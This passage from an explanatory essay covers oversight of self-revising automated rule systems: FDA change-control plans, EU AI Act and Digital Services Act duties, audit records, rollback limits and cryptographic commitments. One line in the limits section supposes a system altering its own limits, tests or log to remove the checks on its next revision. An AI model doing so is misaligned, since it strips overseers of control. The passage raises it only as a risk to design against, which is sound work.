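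The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends the same three elements. The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. Under the 2024 text, a manufacturer that departs from its plan may face seizure of its devices or an injunction.

One of FDA's examples is software that warns intensive care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a fixed margin of the original device's. FDA doesn't specify the numbers, but if the original detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is two percentage points, a first update that detects 89% passes, leaving sampling error aside. A second update that detects 87.5% fails, although it is only 1.5 points worse than the first. FDA recommends testing each update against both the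 original and the latest version, which guards against bio-creep, the accumulation of small losses over successive updates.

Bio-creep could also occur between manufacturers, because many bring a device to the US market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The law therefore requires them to compare the new device with the version of the existing device that FDA authorised, before any changes made under that device's plan. A changed version can serve as the standard only after FDA has cleared it in a later application.

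The plan should also state that if an update fails its tests, the manufacturer will record the failure and not release the update. The manufacturer may test again only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. Without this limit, the manufacturer could repeat the test until a bad update passed by luck.

### What falls outside the plan

A plan cannot change what a device is for, and FDA expects that a plan can rarely cover changes to the patients or conditions the device is meant for. In the intensive care example, suppose the retrained software can also predict instability before it begins, while its sensitivity and false alarm rate stay the same. The manufacturer still needs a new application before it can advertise this ability, because its plan contained no method for testing predictions. Similarly, an operator that finds its scam filter can also recognise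 insults should not let the filter start removing them.

Changes to the plan generally need a new application. FDA also wants the plan to cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so a plan to "improve the rules whenever users complain" would probably not qualify.

FDA is more cautious about updates that the software releases without human review. It will consider plans that include them, but notes that they add complexity and suggests limiting what they can change. On rollback, FDA asks in the 2024 text only whether the manufacturer will have criteria or a plan for returning to an earlier version. The medical precedent is therefore more useful for planned retraining than for a system that writes new rules every night.

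Regulators are still extending the approach. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finished a document on how its members could adopt such plans. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists final guidance on these plans for medical devices generally as an agency priority. In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release.

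### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a similar exception. The provider of a high-risk system must put it through a conformity assessment before release and again after any substantial modification. If the system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications. But for most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider does the assessment itself, so it can approve its own plan for changes, whereas in the United States the FDA reviews the plan.

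The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. To find such bias, they may need data on people's ethnicity or religion, which EU law specially protects. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, also allows providers of other AI systems to use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and mentions feedback loops as a particular reason. But providers must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, or sooner if the retention period ends. They may then be unable to check whether the next revision has brought the bias back.

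High-risk systems must automatically log events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers must also collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. The Commission originally had to issue a binding template for providers' monitoring plans, but after the amendments it must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027.

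The amendments also postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms the new dates. The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or for access to essential services, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

A system already on the market by the relevant date can stay exempt until its design changes significantly. The operator of a self-revising system could argue that the system's design is its revision loop, which never changes, even if every rule the loop produces is new. The recital that explains the exemption does not specify how much change is significant.

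Many enforcement systems fall outside these rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, but it excludes detecting financial fraud and doesn't mention ordinary content moderation. For AI built into a very large platform, the European Union's amendments make the Digital Services Act's risk assessments and audits the starting point.

### Notice, reasons and audits under the Digital Services Act

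The Digital Services Act requires online services to describe their moderation tools, including any algorithms, in their terms and conditions, and to tell users about significant changes to those terms. When a service removes or demotes a post, it generally has to give the author a statement of reasons that covers the facts, the rule applied, any use of automation and the ways to appeal.

Suppose a filter lowers its threshold from 0.80 to 0.78 and removes a post with a score of 0.79. The terms have not changed, so the platform probably doesn't have to announce anything. The statement of reasons will cite the same rule and need not mention the threshold or the version of the rule set. The author can't tell from the statement that the post would have stayed up under the old threshold.

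Very large platforms must also assess their risks at least once a year, and before they introduce any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must keep the supporting documents for at least three years. A series of small revisions could fail to trigger an advance assessment, because no single revision is likely to have a critical impact.

The yearly audits cover the whole period, but an auditor may have time to test only some versions. Suppose a platform releases a version every week, and two of the year's 52 versions are faulty. An auditor who tests ten versions at random has a 65% chance of missing both. If the platform records how many verdicts each version changed, the auditor can start with the versions that changed the most.

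An auditor should also check whether small adjustments must pass the same tests as new models. Meta says it compares a new AI system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the system only if it consistently performs better than current methods. After deployment, Meta can "quickly adjust or refine" a model if problems arise. Meta does not say whether an adjusted model must pass the original tests again.

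### Rules changed without public notice

The legal scholar Danielle Citron described an earlier version of this problem in *Technological Due Process* (2008). US government agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and accept comments before adopting it. They also have to give people notice and a chance to be heard before taking away their benefits. Citron argued that software can undermine both protections, because programmers change the rules when they translate them into code.

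In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. Nobody had proposed these rules, so the public could not comment on them. A person who lost benefits could appeal, but a hearing about the facts of the case might not reveal that the software had applied the wrong rule. Citron called for audit trails showing the rules behind each decision, more testing, public access to the code, and training for hearing officers to trust computers less.

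An agency can't hold a public consultation on every overnight revision a self-revising system makes, but it could consult on the limits within which the system may change, then publish a readable list of the revisions. US constitutional due process does not bind private platforms, and the digital rights group EFF argues that many safeguards advocates have sought for automated moderation are not yet fully in place. A platform could still adopt the same practice voluntarily. To avoid helping spammers, it could describe a revision's effect without giving the exact threshold, such as by announcing that it now removes more shortened links from new accounts.

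### Limits for a moderation filter

The table shows how an operator might set limits for a network with a million posts a day. The spam threshold starts at 0.80, and the frozen reference is the last version the policy team approved. Every revision still has to pass the release gate.

| Part of the rule set | The system may change alone | A person must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Spam and scams | Hate speech, threats, political content and any new category |
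| Threshold | Between 0.75 and 0.85, by up to 0.01 a day | Larger or faster changes |
| Written rules | New spellings, phrases and links under an existing rule | New rules, deletions, exceptions and changes to the order |
| Precedents | New cases that two reviewers labelled the same way | New labels for stored cases |
| Classifier | Retraining on confirmed labels | A new base model or source of feedback |
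| Effect on verdicts | Up to 500 changes a day from the last version and 2,000 from the frozen reference | More than either number |

The limits on verdicts matter most, because a small edit, such as adding one popular link to a spam rule, could remove thousands of posts. Revision A from the first section, which removed 2,200 more posts a day, would go to a person. So would the seventh in a series of revisions that each removed 300 more posts, because together they would change 2,100 verdicts.

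The operator also needs to limit changed verdicts for particular groups. If all 500 changed verdicts fell on the dialect speakers in the first section, who write 20,000 permitted posts a day, the revision could remove one in 40 of those posts. With a limit of 0.2% for each group, the revision would go to a person once it changed the verdicts on more than 40 of those posts.

The system must not be able to change these limits, the release gate, the test cases or the log. Otherwise, it could remove the check that would have stopped its next revision.

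Some threats appear when nobody is available to approve a rule change. In such an emergency, the operator could let the system exceed its limits for 72 hours, after which the old rules return unless a person renews the change. With an expiry date, Meta would have had to decide whether to keep the temporary thresholds it introduced in October 2023.

The system should automatically roll back a revision when its effects differ sharply from the forecast. Suppose replay predicts that a revision will remove 240 more posts a day, or ten an hour. After the release, the old version keeps running in shadow for comparison, and the new version turns out to remove 100 more posts an hour than the old one. The software should then restore the old version and alert a person. A rise in total removals would be a poor trigger, because a wave of spam increases removals under both versions.

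If the rollback takes six hours, the new version will have removed about 600 posts that the old one would have left up. To restore them, the operator needs to know which version removed each post.

### The record behind one decision

An auditor needs everything that affected the verdict in order to replay a decision. Judging whether the rules behind it were sound also requires the history of their latest revision.

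| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | The post's text and link and the account's age, exactly as the filter received them |
| Rule-set version | 412 |
| Model version | The exact weights, instructions and settings |
| Retrieved precedents | The 16 nearest cases, with their labels and similarity scores at the time |
| Score and threshold | 0.79 and 0.78 |
| Verdict | Removed on May 12 at 14:05 |
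| Evidence behind the revision | 31 user reports, two reviewers' labels and the replay results |
| Approver | The policy manager who signed off the revision, because it moved the threshold by more than 0.01 |

In this example, version 411 had a threshold of 0.80, so the post would have stayed up. The auditor can see that the revision caused the removal, and can read the reports and test results that led to the revision.

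The operator has to record the precedents' labels separately, because someone may relabel a stored case later. It should also save any answer from a language model, so that the auditor can read it even if nobody can reproduce the answer.

These records take up little space for text, but far more for images and video. If each text record needs two kilobytes and refers to a stored copy of the rule set, a million decisions a day produce about 730 gigabytes a year.

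The operator should also keep each record until the time for complaints has passed and any pending complaint is settled. Under the Digital Services Act, users of most platforms have at least six months to complain about a decision. An operator that kept records only for the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs could delete them just as the last complaints came in.

### Proving which rules were in force

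An operator could alter these records after a complaint. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues, proposes a technical safeguard meant to ensure procedural regularity, meaning that an operator applies the same rules to everyone and commits to them before it knows whom they will affect.

One of their tools is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The operator runs its rule set and a secret random number through a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint before the rules take effect. Later, the operator shows the rules and the secret number to an auditor, who repeats the calculation and checks that the fingerprints match.

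As a toy example, suppose the rule set is just a threshold of 0.80 and the secret number is 4271. The operator writes them together as 804271, squares it, divides the result by 10,007 and publishes the remainder, 1889, as the fingerprint. If the operator later claims that the threshold was 0.78, the auditor calculates the fingerprint from 784271 and gets 5923 instead of 1889, so the claim fails.

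The operator could easily cheat this toy hash by claiming that the threshold was 0.78 and the secret number was 4257, because 784257 also gives 1889. A real hash function such as SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. The secret number is also necessary, because without it a spammer could calculate the fingerprint for every threshold from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which one matched.

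Commitments suit self-revising systems because the operator can keep its rules secret from spammers and still prove later what they were. The operator has to publish a new fingerprint before each version takes effect. It should apply that version only to later posts, since a revision often responds to particular posts whose authors are already known. If it applies the new rules to older posts, it should tell the people who wrote them that the rules have changed.

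A matching fingerprint shows that the operator had fixed a rule set by a certain date. It doesn't show that the rules were fair, accurate or consistent with the policy, or that the system used them in a particular case. The auditor can check whether the system used them by replaying the case. Kroll and colleagues also suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let an operator prove, without revealing the committed rules, that it applied them. These proofs take far more computing power than the decision itself, which makes them hard to use with large models.

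Neither replay nor a zero-knowledge proof helps if the operator recorded a false input or left the decision out of the log. The operator can make omissions easier to detect by including a receipt number in every statement of reasons. An auditor can then collect these numbers from users and look for the matching records in the log.
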